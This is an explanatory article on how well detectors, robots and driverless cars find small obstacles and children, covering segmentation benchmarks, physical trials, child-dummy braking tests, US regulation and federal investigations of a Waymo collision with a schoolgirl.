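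Other detectors search for whatever a user describes in words, as Grounding DINO did in the label checks. They use networks trained on captioned pictures to match words with parts of a picture. A user could type "exhaust pipe", but would have to think of it in advance. A general word such as "obstacle" covers more objects, but the match is vaguer because a box is an obstacle in the lane but harmless on a doorstep.

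*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using text only for the 19 known classes. The worse a pixel matches all of them, the higher its anomaly score. On pictures where the unknown object could be large and anywhere in the scene, the method scored 95.1, against 88.7 for Mask2Anomaly, a similar method without text. On small obstacles in the road, it scored 91.0 and Mask2Anomaly scored 93.3. Text apparently helps more with large unknown objects than with small ones.

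### Lost and Found and its successors

Pinggera and colleagues, most of them at the carmaker Daimler, also published the pictures they had used. Their *Lost and Found* collection has 112 short recordings from 13 street scenes, with labels on every tenth frame, or 2,104 frames in total. It shows 37 types of object, including a pallet, a tyre, a football and a toy car. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists toys with animals under "emotional hazards" in its summary of the collection. The published results leave out some objects less than 5 centimetres high.

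Fishyscapes reuses 375 of these pictures with more detailed labels. Blum and colleagues published 100 and withheld the other 275 so that developers could not tune their methods to the test. They also pasted animals, furniture and other objects into ordinary street pictures. Such pictures are easy to make, but a method may score well on them by detecting signs of the pasting.

The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 327 pictures of 388 obstacles, including stuffed toys, sledges and tree stumps. Chan and colleagues chose 31 types of object and included pictures with snow, at night and on wet roads. The track's labels are also secret.

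Lost and Found originally included children among its obstacles. Blum and colleagues removed those recordings because people are a known class in Cityscapes, and Chan and colleagues did the same in their cleaned version of the test pictures, which has 1,709 objects in 1,043 pictures. Scores on these benchmarks therefore don't show how often a method misses a child.

Many of these small objects appear larger in the pictures than they would to a car that still had room to stop. In the cleaned Lost and Found, the average object covers 0.08 percent of the picture, or about 1,700 pixels, equal to a square 41 pixels wide. A 15-centimetre box is that wide at 8 metres. The Lost and Found camera magnifies more than twice as strongly as the 1,000-pixel camera used in earlier examples. With that earlier camera, the box would have to be less than 4 metres away to look as wide. Obstacles in SegmentMeIfYouCan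 range from 18 pixels, a square about four pixels wide, to 77,435 pixels. Chan and colleagues group their results by size in pixels, not by distance.

### How a high pixel score hides a missed object

Most papers rank methods by average precision, but they count pixels instead of objects, so a miss is an obstacle pixel left unmarked and a false alarm is a road pixel marked as an obstacle. A second measure is the share of road pixels that a method wrongly marks when its threshold is set to find 95 percent of the obstacle pixels.

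Suppose a test contains three obstacles: a crate that covers 9,500 pixels, a ball that covers 400 and an exhaust pipe that covers 100. Suppose also that a method marks the crate perfectly but gives the ball and the pipe lower anomaly scores than any part of the road.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Obstacle pixels found | 9,500 of 10,000 (95%) |
| Average precision over pixels | about 95 out of 100 |
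| Road wrongly marked when 95% of obstacle pixels are found | 0% |
| Objects found | 1 of 3 |

By both pixel measures this is an excellent method, yet a car relying on it would drive into the ball and the pipe. Pinggera and colleagues warned of this bias in 2016 and added a score that counts every object equally. Chan and colleagues score each object by its overlap with the marked area, adjusted so that a method loses nothing for marking two neighbouring objects as one. They then compute

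F1 = 2 × objects found ÷ (2 × objects found + objects missed + false alarms)

and average it over pass marks from 0.25 to 0.75. In the example, F1 is 2 ÷ (2 + 2), or 50 out of 100.

Their results show that a method with a higher pixel score can miss more obstacles. The method that scored 85.1 over pixels missed 136 of the 388 obstacles (35 percent), even with the lowest pass mark, 0.25. A method from *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020), which fills in what the road should look like and compares that with the picture, scored only 52.6 over pixels but missed just 79 obstacles (20 percent). However, it raised 580 false alarms, against 151 for the other method.

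The object counts also depend on a size filter. The benchmark's standard procedure deletes any marked area smaller than 50 pixels, although the smallest real obstacle covers only 18. For the method that scored 85.1, the filter removed 600 of 758 false alarms at a pass mark of 0.5 without adding any misses. The method had evidently either missed the smallest obstacles already or marked too large an area around them.

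### The best recent results

Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, compared about 25 methods by both kinds of score. These are some of the strongest, with all scores out of 100:

| Method | Obstacle track, pixels | Obstacle track, objects (F1) | Lost and Found, pixels | Lost and Found, objects (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 95.1 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 59.3 |
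| UEM | 94.4 | 43.3 | 81.0 | 46.5 |
| LR | 92.0 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 72.6 |
| PixOOD | 88.9 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 44.4 |

On both collections, the method with the best pixel score is well behind LR at detecting objects. But to find 95 percent of the obstacle pixels in Lost and Found, LR would need a threshold so low that it marked the entire road as an obstacle. It evidently scores some parts of obstacles no higher than plain asphalt.

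In the 2026 comparison by Mu and colleagues, the highest pixel scores are 95.3 on the obstacle track, by MultiShiftSeg, and 93.6 on the Lost and Found pictures in Fishyscapes, by PixOOD. The best result with text prompts on those Lost and Found pictures in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) is 75.0. When MultiShiftSeg finds 95 percent of the obstacle pixels, it wrongly marks 0.07 percent of the road. The obstacle pictures are 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), and about 39 percent of that area is road. The wrongly marked area therefore averages about 570 pixels per picture, roughly the area of an object 24 pixels square.

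No breakdown by object size seems to exist for these leading methods. The best available is from 2021, when Chan and colleagues sorted the obstacles into eight size groups and tested 11 methods. The smaller the obstacles were, the more of them the methods missed completely, without marking even one pixel. The newer methods score much higher overall, but size still seems to matter. LARAD scored only 77.8 on Fishyscapes' Lost and Found pictures, which its developers attribute to the many extremely small, isolated obstacles there. A method that judges objects by their surroundings has little information to use when the object is tiny and the road around it is empty.

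Patch size probably matters too. De Martino and colleagues ran PixOOD on Lost and Found with two versions of its underlying network. The version with 14-pixel-wide patches scored 87.5, while the version with 16-pixel patches scored 78.9. They think the coarser patches are the likely reason for the lower score. At 25 metres, a 15-centimetre box is 14 pixels wide on this camera, so it fills one patch at best. On railway pictures with computer-generated obstacles, shrinking the pictures from 1,792 to 640 pixels wide cut the 16-pixel version's score from 56.8 to 10.6. The 14-pixel version's score fell only from 43.6 to 39.5, and it could process 75 of the smaller pictures a second on a small on-board computer.

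Figures by distance come from detectors that were trained to name the obstacles. *SynRailObs* (2025) tested four such detectors on a railway, and their average precision fell from 69–74 within 15 metres to 42–48 at 60 to 75 metres. Obstacles 70 metres away were smaller than 20 pixels. They were also rare in the training pictures, so the drop cannot be attributed to distance alone. A detector that was not trained on these obstacles would presumably do no better.

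Small obstacles are even harder to detect in poor light. Chan and colleagues tested their methods on the pictures published with the 2020 lidar program for small obstacles. Many are dark or blurred because their makers wanted to test several sensors together. The best camera-only method missed 1,100 of 1,203 obstacles.

### Staged objects on a few roads

Lost and Found has thousands of labelled objects but only 13 scenes, and many of its frames are nearly identical. SegmentMeIfYouCan has more variety, though it has only 8 scenes. Researchers placed most of the objects in both datasets on the road, so the images can't show how often cars encounter an object such as an exhaust pipe, or what it looks like after traffic has flattened it.

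The tests also score only the road area, so the method doesn't have to find the road itself. When de Martino and colleagues scored PixOOD on the whole picture, its average precision on Lost and Found dropped from 87.5 to 0.2. Obstacles make up about 0.1 percent of the pixels, so marking pixels at random would have done almost as well. The drop probably exaggerates the problem. Blum and colleagues point out that the original labels cover only the obstacles and, roughly, the road, so an unfamiliar object in a front garden counts as a false alarm. Still, a real car has to find the edge of the road itself, and if it gets the edge wrong, it may ignore a toy at the kerb.

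Nearly all these scores treat each picture separately, so they don't measure how many frames in a row a detector misses an object. *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution Objects* (Maag, Chan and colleagues, 2022) provides 20 videos of a camera approaching bags, balls, toys and other objects on the street, with 1,129 labelled frames and the distance to each object. It also proposes measuring the share of frames in which a tracker follows the object. But the videos start 20 metres from the object, and the car in the earlier examples needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour, so at that speed it would have to react to the first frames.

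The scored area is also wrong for a low-flying drone, because it covers obstacles that stand or lie on the road and would leave out a wire or branch at the drone's height.

Pavements have different obstacles, and some recent datasets show them from a walker's height. For *PEDESTRIAN*, Thoma, Theodosiou and colleagues (2025) filmed 340 videos in Nicosia with phones held at chest height, by day, under cloud and at night. The 82,120 frames show 29 types of obstacle, including damaged paving, street furniture and parked vehicles. Each video focuses on one obstacle, which makes it easier to find than it would be on a cluttered pavement.

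Camera height changes how objects on the ground look. To a level camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, mounted 1.3 metres up (about chest height), a manhole cover 60 centimetres across and 3 metres ahead appears 88 pixels high. From half a metre up, about where a small delivery robot might carry its camera, it appears 34 pixels high. From a car's camera 1.2 metres up and 20 metres away, it would appear less than 2 pixels high. Pictures taken at chest height therefore resemble a pavement robot's view more than pictures taken from a car do, but they cannot replace pictures taken from the robot's height. They also focus on hazards to people on foot, who can step over a kerb that would stop a robot.

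*ROD-Dataset* (Zandi, Azami and colleagues, 2026) combines 29 public collections with new pictures from Tehran and Toronto, taken at eye level and at the height of a phone in the hand. It has 24,326 pictures and 25 classes, including stairs, manholes, benches and fire hydrants. Zandi and colleagues trained six small detectors on it. The detector that missed the fewest objects still missed 11 percent, and it was not the one with the highest average precision. These detectors had learned the names of everything in the test, so the 11 percent does not measure how often they would miss an unfamiliar object. It may also be too low for familiar objects, because Zandi and colleagues accepted a batch of their own pictures only if a small test detector could find at least 90 percent of the objects in it. They rephotographed the batches that failed, which would tend to keep the hardest views out of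 the collection.

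## Physical trials with robots, drones and child-sized dummies

A robot's detector can score well on photographs and the robot may still fail to stop. The detection may come too late, the planner may not act on it, or the braking distance may be longer than the remaining gap. A trial with a real machine and a real object tests all these steps together, but such trials are slow. Most consist of ten or twenty runs, which leaves the true failure rate very uncertain.

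### A walking robot and low obstacles

In *REASAN*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to avoid obstacles in simulation and then tested it in the real world. The robot has one lidar at the front, above its head. One neural network turns the last 15 lidar scans into 180 distances, one for every 2 degrees around the robot. Two other networks use these distances to choose a safe speed and direction.

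All the obstacles in the simulation were at least 50 centimetres high. The real robot avoided obstacles as low as 34 centimetres, but not one of 30 centimetres, which its lidar could not detect. Most adults lying on their backs are less than 30 centimetres high. The network handled lower obstacles than any in its training, so the limit came from the position of the lidar, and adding lower obstacles to the simulation would not have helped. Tests on photographs usually do not separate the effects of training from those of sensor position. Yuan and colleagues suggest mounting a second lidar closer to the ground and retraining only the network that processes the scans. They do not say how many runs they made with the low obstacles, so the two heights show roughly where avoidance stopped, but not how reliable it was just above that point.

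The main trials used taller obstacles. The robot crossed a 40-square-metre test area at up to 2 metres a second, ten times among fixed obstacles, ten times with a person who might suddenly block the way, and ten times with a dead end and a person moving unpredictably nearby. It hit nothing in these 30 crossings. But a robot that collided in 9.5 percent of crossings would still have a one in twenty chance of completing 30 without a collision, so the trials rule out only higher collision rates. In the simulator's most crowded scene, 20 percent of runs ended early, presumably mostly because of collisions. The real robot also fell over when a small box on a long rod approached quickly from behind and above. The simulation had not included small overhanging objects.

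### Searching a road for litter

A walking robot needs to detect kerbs and boxes because it might trip over them, whereas a search robot's task is to find small objects. In *SAFARI*, Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues (2026) sent a larger four-legged robot on 11 missions to find hazards at three outdoor sites. At one site, a 320-square-metre stretch of road, they set out eight objects, ranging in height from a one-metre rubbish bin to a 15-centimetre drinks can. The robot's detector, YOLOE, looks for whatever the operator names, in this case "trash can", "bottle" and "can".

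A search robot must decide when it has looked at a patch of ground well enough. If the detector reports nothing, the patch may be empty, or it may contain an object too small to detect from that distance. The operator therefore enters the radius of the object to search for. The program assumes the detector can find any object at least 40 pixels wide and none less than 18 pixels wide, and it converts these widths into distances using the camera formula given earlier.

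The figures in the paper imply a focal length of about 360 pixels, so an object with a radius of 0.2 metres (40 centimetres wide) spans 40 pixels at 3.6 metres and 18 pixels at 8 metres. If the robot looks at a patch from less than 3.6 metres away and detects nothing, the program counts this as full evidence that the patch is clear. It gives less weight to evidence from further away. With the radius set to 1.2 metres, the distance for full evidence grows to nearly 22 metres. The program doesn't use such evidence from beyond 6 metres, so all the evidence it uses counts in full.

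| Radius setting | Time | Distance walked | Area marked as searched | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 744 seconds | 313 m | 99.9% | 8 of 8 |
| 1.2 m | 570 seconds | 246 m | 99.9% | 4 of 8 |

The larger setting took 23 percent less time because the robot could make long passes instead of sweeping back and forth. The robot still found both bins, but it missed half of the objects, and all the ones it missed were small. The finished map didn't show this, because the program calculates the searched area from the same assumption about size and so marked practically the whole area as searched in both runs.

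Each row of the table is a single run. Four more road missions used the 0.2-metre setting with changes to the route planning, the camera mount or both, and found 8, 6, 6 and 6 of the objects. Some of the difference between 8 and 4 may therefore be chance. A shorter mission time alone does not explain the difference, since one of the four missions finished in only 471 seconds by searching nearby ground first and still found 6.

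Even the smaller setting is too large for a drinks can. Under the program's rule, a 15-centimetre can is undetectable beyond 3 metres, yet the program counts a view from 3.6 metres as full evidence that no object is there. The robot probably found the cans because its tight sweeps happened to bring it close to them.

Kafkasyali and colleagues also measured how often YOLOE detected each kind of object in single frames. It found the bins in more than 90 percent of frames out to 6 metres, but rarely found bottles or orange hazard plates beyond 3.5 metres. The plates were 40 centimetres wide, much larger than a bottle, but at the best distance the detector found them in only 25 percent of frames, compared with 52 percent for bottles, so size was not the only influence. It found the plates less reliably when some were in sunlight and others in shade. At the third site, a partly collapsed building,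 the objects were people and bags that did not stand out well from the rubble. Over three missions the robot found 6 of 12, and it also misidentified rubble as a person.

### A drone that steers by echoes

The smallest drones cannot lift a lidar. *MilliWatt Ultrasound for Navigation in Visually Degraded Environments on Palm-Sized Aerial Robots* (Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone 16 centimetres across that avoids obstacles with two ultrasonic sensors. An echo from the left reaches the left sensor slightly sooner, which gives the direction of the obstacle. The propellers also produce ultrasound, and at hovering power their noise is stronger than the echo from a 6-centimetre pole one metre away. The drone therefore has a foam shield between its propellers and sensors, and a neural network searches the last 32 readings, which cover about 0.8 seconds, for a pattern that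 noise alone would not produce.

One indoor course had seven poles, 2 to 6 centimetres thick, made of plastic or aluminium. The drone got through without touching anything in 80.95 percent of 21 runs, which is 17 runs. Two decimal places suggest a precision that 21 runs cannot provide. To find out how wide the uncertainty is, suppose that the drone has some fixed true success rate. If that rate were 58 percent, it would have only a 2.5 percent chance of succeeding 17 times or more. If it were 95 percent, it would have about a 2.5 percent chance of succeeding 17 times or fewer. The true rate could be anywhere between these limits, so the drone may crash in as few as one run in twenty or as many as two in five. The same calculation for the other indoor courses gives similarly wide ranges:

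| Course | Successful runs | Success rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin poles | 17 of 21 | 81% | 58–95% |
| Transparent film | 17 of 22 | 77% | 55–92% |
| Boxes in artificial snow | 15 of 20 | 75% | 51–91% |
| Boxes in dense fog | 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% |
| Play tunnels in near darkness | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% |

The ranges overlap too much to tell from the table whether poles are harder to avoid than boxes in fog. Narrowing the range for the poles to about 5 percentage points either side would take about 240 flights. Velmurugan and colleagues flew each course until they had used up six charged batteries. In three forests, the success rate was 91 percent among sparse trees, 77 percent at medium density and 86 percent in the densest. Chance or wind is a more likely explanation for this order than an advantage of dense forest.

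Small trials can reveal large differences between methods. On a course of mixed obstacles, the new method completed 13 of 23 runs, while an older method that used a single sensor of the same model completed 1 of 17. Flying into the net around the test area counted as a failure for both methods.

The drone detected thin poles only when they were less than 40 centimetres away, which left it less than 0.4 seconds to dodge at 1 metre a second. In a separate test with larger obstacles, its success rate fell from 100 percent at 1 metre a second to 73 percent at 2 metres a second. Some crashes among the poles had a cause other than late detection. Some of the poles were less than half a metre apart, so the drone could dodge one and swing its tail into another that it had just passed. The number of crashes therefore doesn't show how many poles the drone failed to detect, especially since it could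 also fail to detect a pole outside its path and not crash.

### A laser stripe for factory robots

Factory robots drive past dropped tools, cables and people's feet, many of which lie in the blind zone close to the robot that its main lidar can't see. Shih, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments*, tested three inexpensive additions for detecting objects on the floor within about half a metre of the robot. Two use a red laser to draw a stripe on the floor and a camera to film it. The laser, camera and a small computer together cost about 207 dollars.

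The simpler version looks for a break in the stripe. A program picks out the laser's colour, corrects the picture for perspective and averages three frames to remove flicker. It gives a warning if it finds a gap of more than about 5 millimetres. Shadows do not set it off, because the program looks only for the laser's light. Under ordinary laboratory lighting, Shih and colleagues placed tools, parts, boxes and human limbs on the stripe, each in four orientations. The system detected all the medium and large objects. It occasionally missed rubber bands and narrow cable ties, mostly at the far end of the stripe, where each pixel covers more floor. These misses made up less than 5 percent of the trials, but the paper does not give the number of trials.

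The second version measures how far the stripe moves. The laser shines down at a slant, so an object in its path catches the light before it reaches the floor, and the stripe appears nearer to the robot. For example, if the laser is 20 centimetres above the floor, the stripe might fall 50 centimetres away. The top of a 4-centimetre box is a fifth of the way up to the laser, so the light hits it a fifth of the distance closer, at 40 centimetres. In the view of a camera 40 centimetres up, directly above the laser, the stripe shifts by about 3 degrees. The program can calculate the height of the box from this shift and the two mounting heights.

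Shih and colleagues measured seven objects this way, with the laser and camera at those heights:

| Object | True height | Measured height |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 40 mm | 63 mm |
| Box | 60 mm | 78 mm |
| Box | 80 mm | 104 mm |
| Aluminium bar | 40 mm | 59 mm |
| Hand | 50 mm | 60 mm |
| Shoe | 60 mm | 79 mm |
| Knee | 120 mm | 113 mm |

They give the typical error (the root mean square) as 17.8 millimetres, although the heights in the table yield 18.1. They consider this accurate enough to sort objects by height. Their rules set the line between small and large at 50 millimetres, and the robot may drive over some small objects but must stop or steer around most large ones. Both 40-millimetre objects were wrongly measured as large. This mistake is safe because it makes the robot stop for something it could have driven over.

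Correcting the height measurements could make the robot less safe. Six of the seven are too high, and the average error is 15 millimetres, so subtracting 15 millimetres from every reading would reduce the typical error to about 10. But the hand would then measure 45 millimetres and count as small. The robot might drive over the hand, because it cannot use the stripe to tell a hand from a tool of the same height.

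The test conditions also favoured the system, because Shih and colleagues positioned each object so that the laser struck its top edge. When a robot drives towards a box, the laser stripe first hits the foot of the box and then climbs, so the program would have to wait for the highest reading. The published tests measured warnings and heights, but not whether a moving robot stopped in time.

The third addition replaces the laser with a camera detector that classifies objects and costs about 257 dollars. It scored 100 percent average precision on artificial pictures that the team made by pasting photographs of 70 items onto pictures of the factory floor. At its working threshold, however, its miss rate ranged from 8 percent for bolts to 18 percent for marker pens. The ten classes in these results are all tools and small parts, so the results don't measure how often the detector misses a hand.

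### Driving at a child dummy

Car safety bodies test the whole process, from detection to braking, on a track with a dummy on a moving platform. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four mid-size cars in 2019. In daylight at 20 miles an hour (32 kilometres an hour), the cars hit a child dummy in 89 percent of runs when it darted out from between two parked cars, and an adult dummy in 60 percent when it crossed in plain view. At 30 miles an hour the pedestrian-detection systems were largely ineffective, and at night they failed to react even to the adult dummy.

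These figures don't show that the cars were worse at detecting children, because the child dummy also came from behind an obstacle, which left less time to react. The main tests since then have the same limitation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, both send a child dummy out from behind parked cars and an adult dummy across an open road. The usual child dummy represents a seven-year-old about 1.15 metres tall. IIHS tests cars at 20 and 40 kilometres an hour, and Euro NCAP's 2023 procedure tests them at up to 60. Both award points for avoiding the dummy or slowing down before hitting it.

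Passing tests like these depends more on how quickly a car reacts than on how far away it can detect a child. Suppose a child dummy moves at 5 kilometres an hour and would reach the middle of the bumper just as the car arrives. The car in the earlier examples, with its half-second delay, needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.4 seconds. In that time the dummy moves 1.9 metres. Half the car's width is about 0.9 metres, so to stop in time the car must react when the dummy is still a metre outside its path. At 19 metres, the dummy is about 60 pixels tall on the 1,000-pixel camera, which is large enough for most detectors. A car can therefore pass the test even if it cannot detect a small child at 50 metres.

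A track test can check a car's planning and braking, which a test on photographs cannot. Uber's car in Tempe waited one second before emergency braking, and no test of its detector would have revealed that delay. On a track, a car with the same delay would hit a dummy that ran out at short notice. But an outside tester could not determine whether the detector, the planner or the brakes caused the collision unless the carmaker released the car's internal records.

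### The US rule at the end of 2026

US regulators intend to make such a test compulsory. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises the standard that NHTSA issued in May 2024. New cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically for them at up to 45 miles an hour (72 kilometres an hour), and for vehicles ahead at up to 90 miles an hour. NHTSA estimated that the whole standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

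The child test in the 2024 US rule uses a dummy that runs out from behind parked cars in daylight while the car approaches at 10 to 50 kilometres an hour. Any contact is a failure, whereas Euro NCAP and IIHS give partial credit for slowing down. In November 2024, NHTSA amended the standard to correct an error in its test for pedestrians hidden by an obstruction, but left it largely unchanged (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024).

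Carmakers opposed the rule, which their trade association predicted would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. In January 2025, the association asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reconsidered the rule, and Harris and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the case was still on hold.

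The September 2029 deadline for major carmakers remains in place until NHTSA adopts the two-year delay it proposed on November 24, 2026. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal's publication in the Federal Register. NHTSA based the proposal partly on preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency's administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". NHTSA's announcement doesn't include failure rates or separate results for child dummies. The proposal would also add a way to check that a braking system can detect its own malfunction and alert the driver.

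Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. Quoted by Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, the group found it especially confusing that the same department was speeding up approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking. The comparison is only partly fair, because a driverless car can use lidar and far more computing power than an ordinary family car. But the delay lets carmakers keep selling cars that have never had to avoid a child dummy under federal law. Nearly all new light vehicles in the US already have some form of automatic braking, so a buyer can't tell how well a car's system works just because it has one.

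Buyers could also misread a new US safety rating as a measure of how well a car detects pedestrians. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, published in September 2026, lists 102 models from 10 manufacturers that met its criteria for protecting pedestrians. The tests fire model heads, including a child's, at the bonnet and windscreen area and measure the likely injuries, so a car with no sensors could pass. NHTSA assesses pedestrian braking separately.

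None of the tests described so far covers a child behind a reversing car, where the bumper may hide a toddler completely. In 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on expanding its ratings to cover automatic rear braking that avoids pedestrians. The change would let buyers see which cars pass, but it would not require carmakers to fit the system.

### Children who do not resemble the dummy

The child dummy stands upright, swings its legs and moves in a straight line at a steady speed. A toddler may crouch over a toy, turn back halfway or lie in the road after a fall, so the sensors must detect a shorter shape or less regular movement. The dummy is also 15 centimetres taller than the 1-metre child in the earlier calculations.

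Children in the dark are another gap in track testing. IIHS's night test uses only adult dummies, and the US rule's child test takes place only in daylight. In picture tests by Li and colleagues, detectors missed 63 percent of children at night, so a track test with a child dummy in the dark would add the most.

Safety bodies publish the dummy's size, its route and the test speeds, so carmakers know them in advance. Anyone can buy the same dummy and adjust a car's software until it brakes. Published tests are partly meant to allow this, but it makes a pass weaker evidence that the car will brake for real children in other clothes. Clothing can matter a good deal. In night tests that IIHS published in 2025, two of three cars mostly failed to avoid an adult dummy wearing reflective strips, although such strips help drivers see people.

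A test track also lacks the bins, hedges, prams and other people that can hide a child or interfere with detection. Engineers can set a system to react to faint detections there without the false alarms that setting would cause on a busy street. The flat steel plate in the US procedure is one check against such oversensitivity, but a city street contains thousands of harmless objects. Robotaxi companies can stage more varied scenes, as Cruise did with a child-sized dummy of its own, but they seldom publish the results.

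Repeating a track test provides less evidence of reliability than it seems to. A car that fails to brake for the dummy one time in ten still has a 59 percent chance of passing five runs in a row. Even 60 runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 5 percent for that dummy, speed and lighting.

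## Investigations of driverless cars and children

Real encounters between children and driverless cars are unplanned, which makes them a fairer test than a dummy on a track. But few become public, and the company involved usually holds most of the evidence. Two cases are documented well enough to analyse. One is a collision between a Waymo taxi and a schoolgirl in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. The other comes from a journalist's 2023 account of internal safety documents from Cruise, a former rival of Waymo.

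### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and was driving north past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. The morning was clear and the road dry. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle on the pavement side, went round the front of it and crossed the road quickly. The vehicle ahead of hers, a Chevrolet Suburban (a large SUV), stood between her and the approaching Waymo. The Waymo, travelling at 17 miles an hour (27 kilometres an hour), braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the far kerb with minor injuries. These preliminary facts come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the school and the car.

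The NTSB has not published when the car detected the girl or how fast it was going when it hit her. Those details come only from Waymo, whose *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and slowed from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) attributes the detection and the heavy braking to the NTSB, but the agency's own summary confirms only that the car braked.

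Waymo's two speeds are enough to estimate how little time the car had. In metres per second they are 7.6 and 2.7. If the car braked at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, then

braking time = (7.6 − 2.7) ÷ 7 = 0.7 seconds

braking distance = (7.6² − 2.7²) ÷ (2 × 7) = 3.6 metres

At 6 miles an hour, the impact speed Waymo gave, the car needed only another half metre to stop, so braking less than a tenth of a second sooner would have prevented the collision. The NTSB's statement that the car came to rest "almost immediately" after the impact gives that speed some support, because stopping from 14 miles an hour would have taken nearly 3 metres.

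According to Waymo, the car detected the girl late because the Suburban occluded her. By its account, the detector, planner and brakes all worked, but the car was too close to stop in time when she came out from behind the Suburban.

The published facts are compatible with Waymo's claim that the car detected the girl immediately, but they don't confirm it. The point of impact allows a rough estimate of the car's reaction time. The girl came from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had crossed about 1.6 metres of its width. If there was a metre between the car and the queue, she had run 2.6 metres since passing the side of the Suburban. At 3 metres a second, that takes almost 0.9 seconds. Braking accounts for 0.7 of those, which leaves less than 0.2 seconds for the car to detect her and apply the brakes, a very quick reaction. At 2 metres a second, she would have been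 in view for 1.3 seconds, and the car would have taken 0.6 seconds to react.

### Approach speed and the modelled driver

A car can't see through an SUV, but it can slow down before passing one. Suppose the car had started braking at the same point, 3.6 metres from the girl, but from a different speed:

| Approach speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 15 mph (24 km/h) | None: the car stops 40 cm short |
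| 17 mph (27 km/h) | 6 mph (10 km/h) |
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 12 mph (19 km/h) |
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 19 mph (31 km/h) |

At 25 miles an hour, the speed limit at that spot, the car would have hit her with about ten times as much energy as at 17. At 15, it would have avoided her. The table understates the effect of speed because it leaves out the distance a car covers before its brakes respond, which is longer for a faster car.

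According to Waymo's computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 miles an hour. With the same brakes, that driver would have started to slow only 1.3 metres before hitting her, 0.3 seconds later than the car did. A computer could plausibly brake 0.3 seconds sooner than a person. But *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child* (Wessling, 2026) notes that the comparison is hard to verify because Waymo released no video.

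The comparison also takes the approach speed as given, since it puts the modelled driver "in this same situation". A driver who had seen the queue outside a school and slowed to 10 miles an hour would have stopped about 80 centimetres short of the girl, even after reacting 0.3 seconds later than the car. Many real drivers would have been going faster. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, said that Waymo's cars keep to the limit in school zones, unlike many people. The model may well be right about reaction time, but it does not test whether 17 miles an hour was a sensible speed.

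### What the federal agencies are asking

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a defect investigation five days after the collision. The agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. It noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It is also examining whether Waymo's cars obey posted speed limits around schools and what they do after an impact. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles.

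The collision happened only about 12 metres past the end of a 15-mile-an-hour zone. If the car braked over the last 3.6 metres, it had 8 to 9 metres in which to speed up from 15 to 17 miles an hour. Gentle acceleration would be enough, so the published facts don't show that the car broke the limit. Neither agency has published the car's speed inside the zone.

NHTSA has asked Waymo for information that would settle most of this, including video of the incident with matching displays of the car's speed, its planned path and the paths it predicted for other road users. It also asked how Waymo's cars detect and classify children, how often each car had driven through a school zone, and how often it had picked up or dropped off passengers in one. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

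Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. The NTSB has still to determine the probable cause.

A separate inquiry concerns school buses. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop signs out. The Austin school district counted 19 cases in the 2025–26 school year. Waymo said that a bus in one Atlanta case had partly blocked a driveway, which kept the car from detecting the signals, according to TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. The company reported no collisions and finished installing a software fix on November 17, 2025. Riggs told KQED in January that the fleet "shouldn't repeat the same error twice" because Waymo can send such fixes to its cars. But most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's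 *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked in 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The rule broken in these incidents protects children whom sensors can't yet detect, such as a child about to step out from in front of the bus. The incidents therefore aren't evidence that the cars fail to detect children. But a car that breaks the rule relies on detecting the child in time, and in Santa Monica detection did not prevent the collision.

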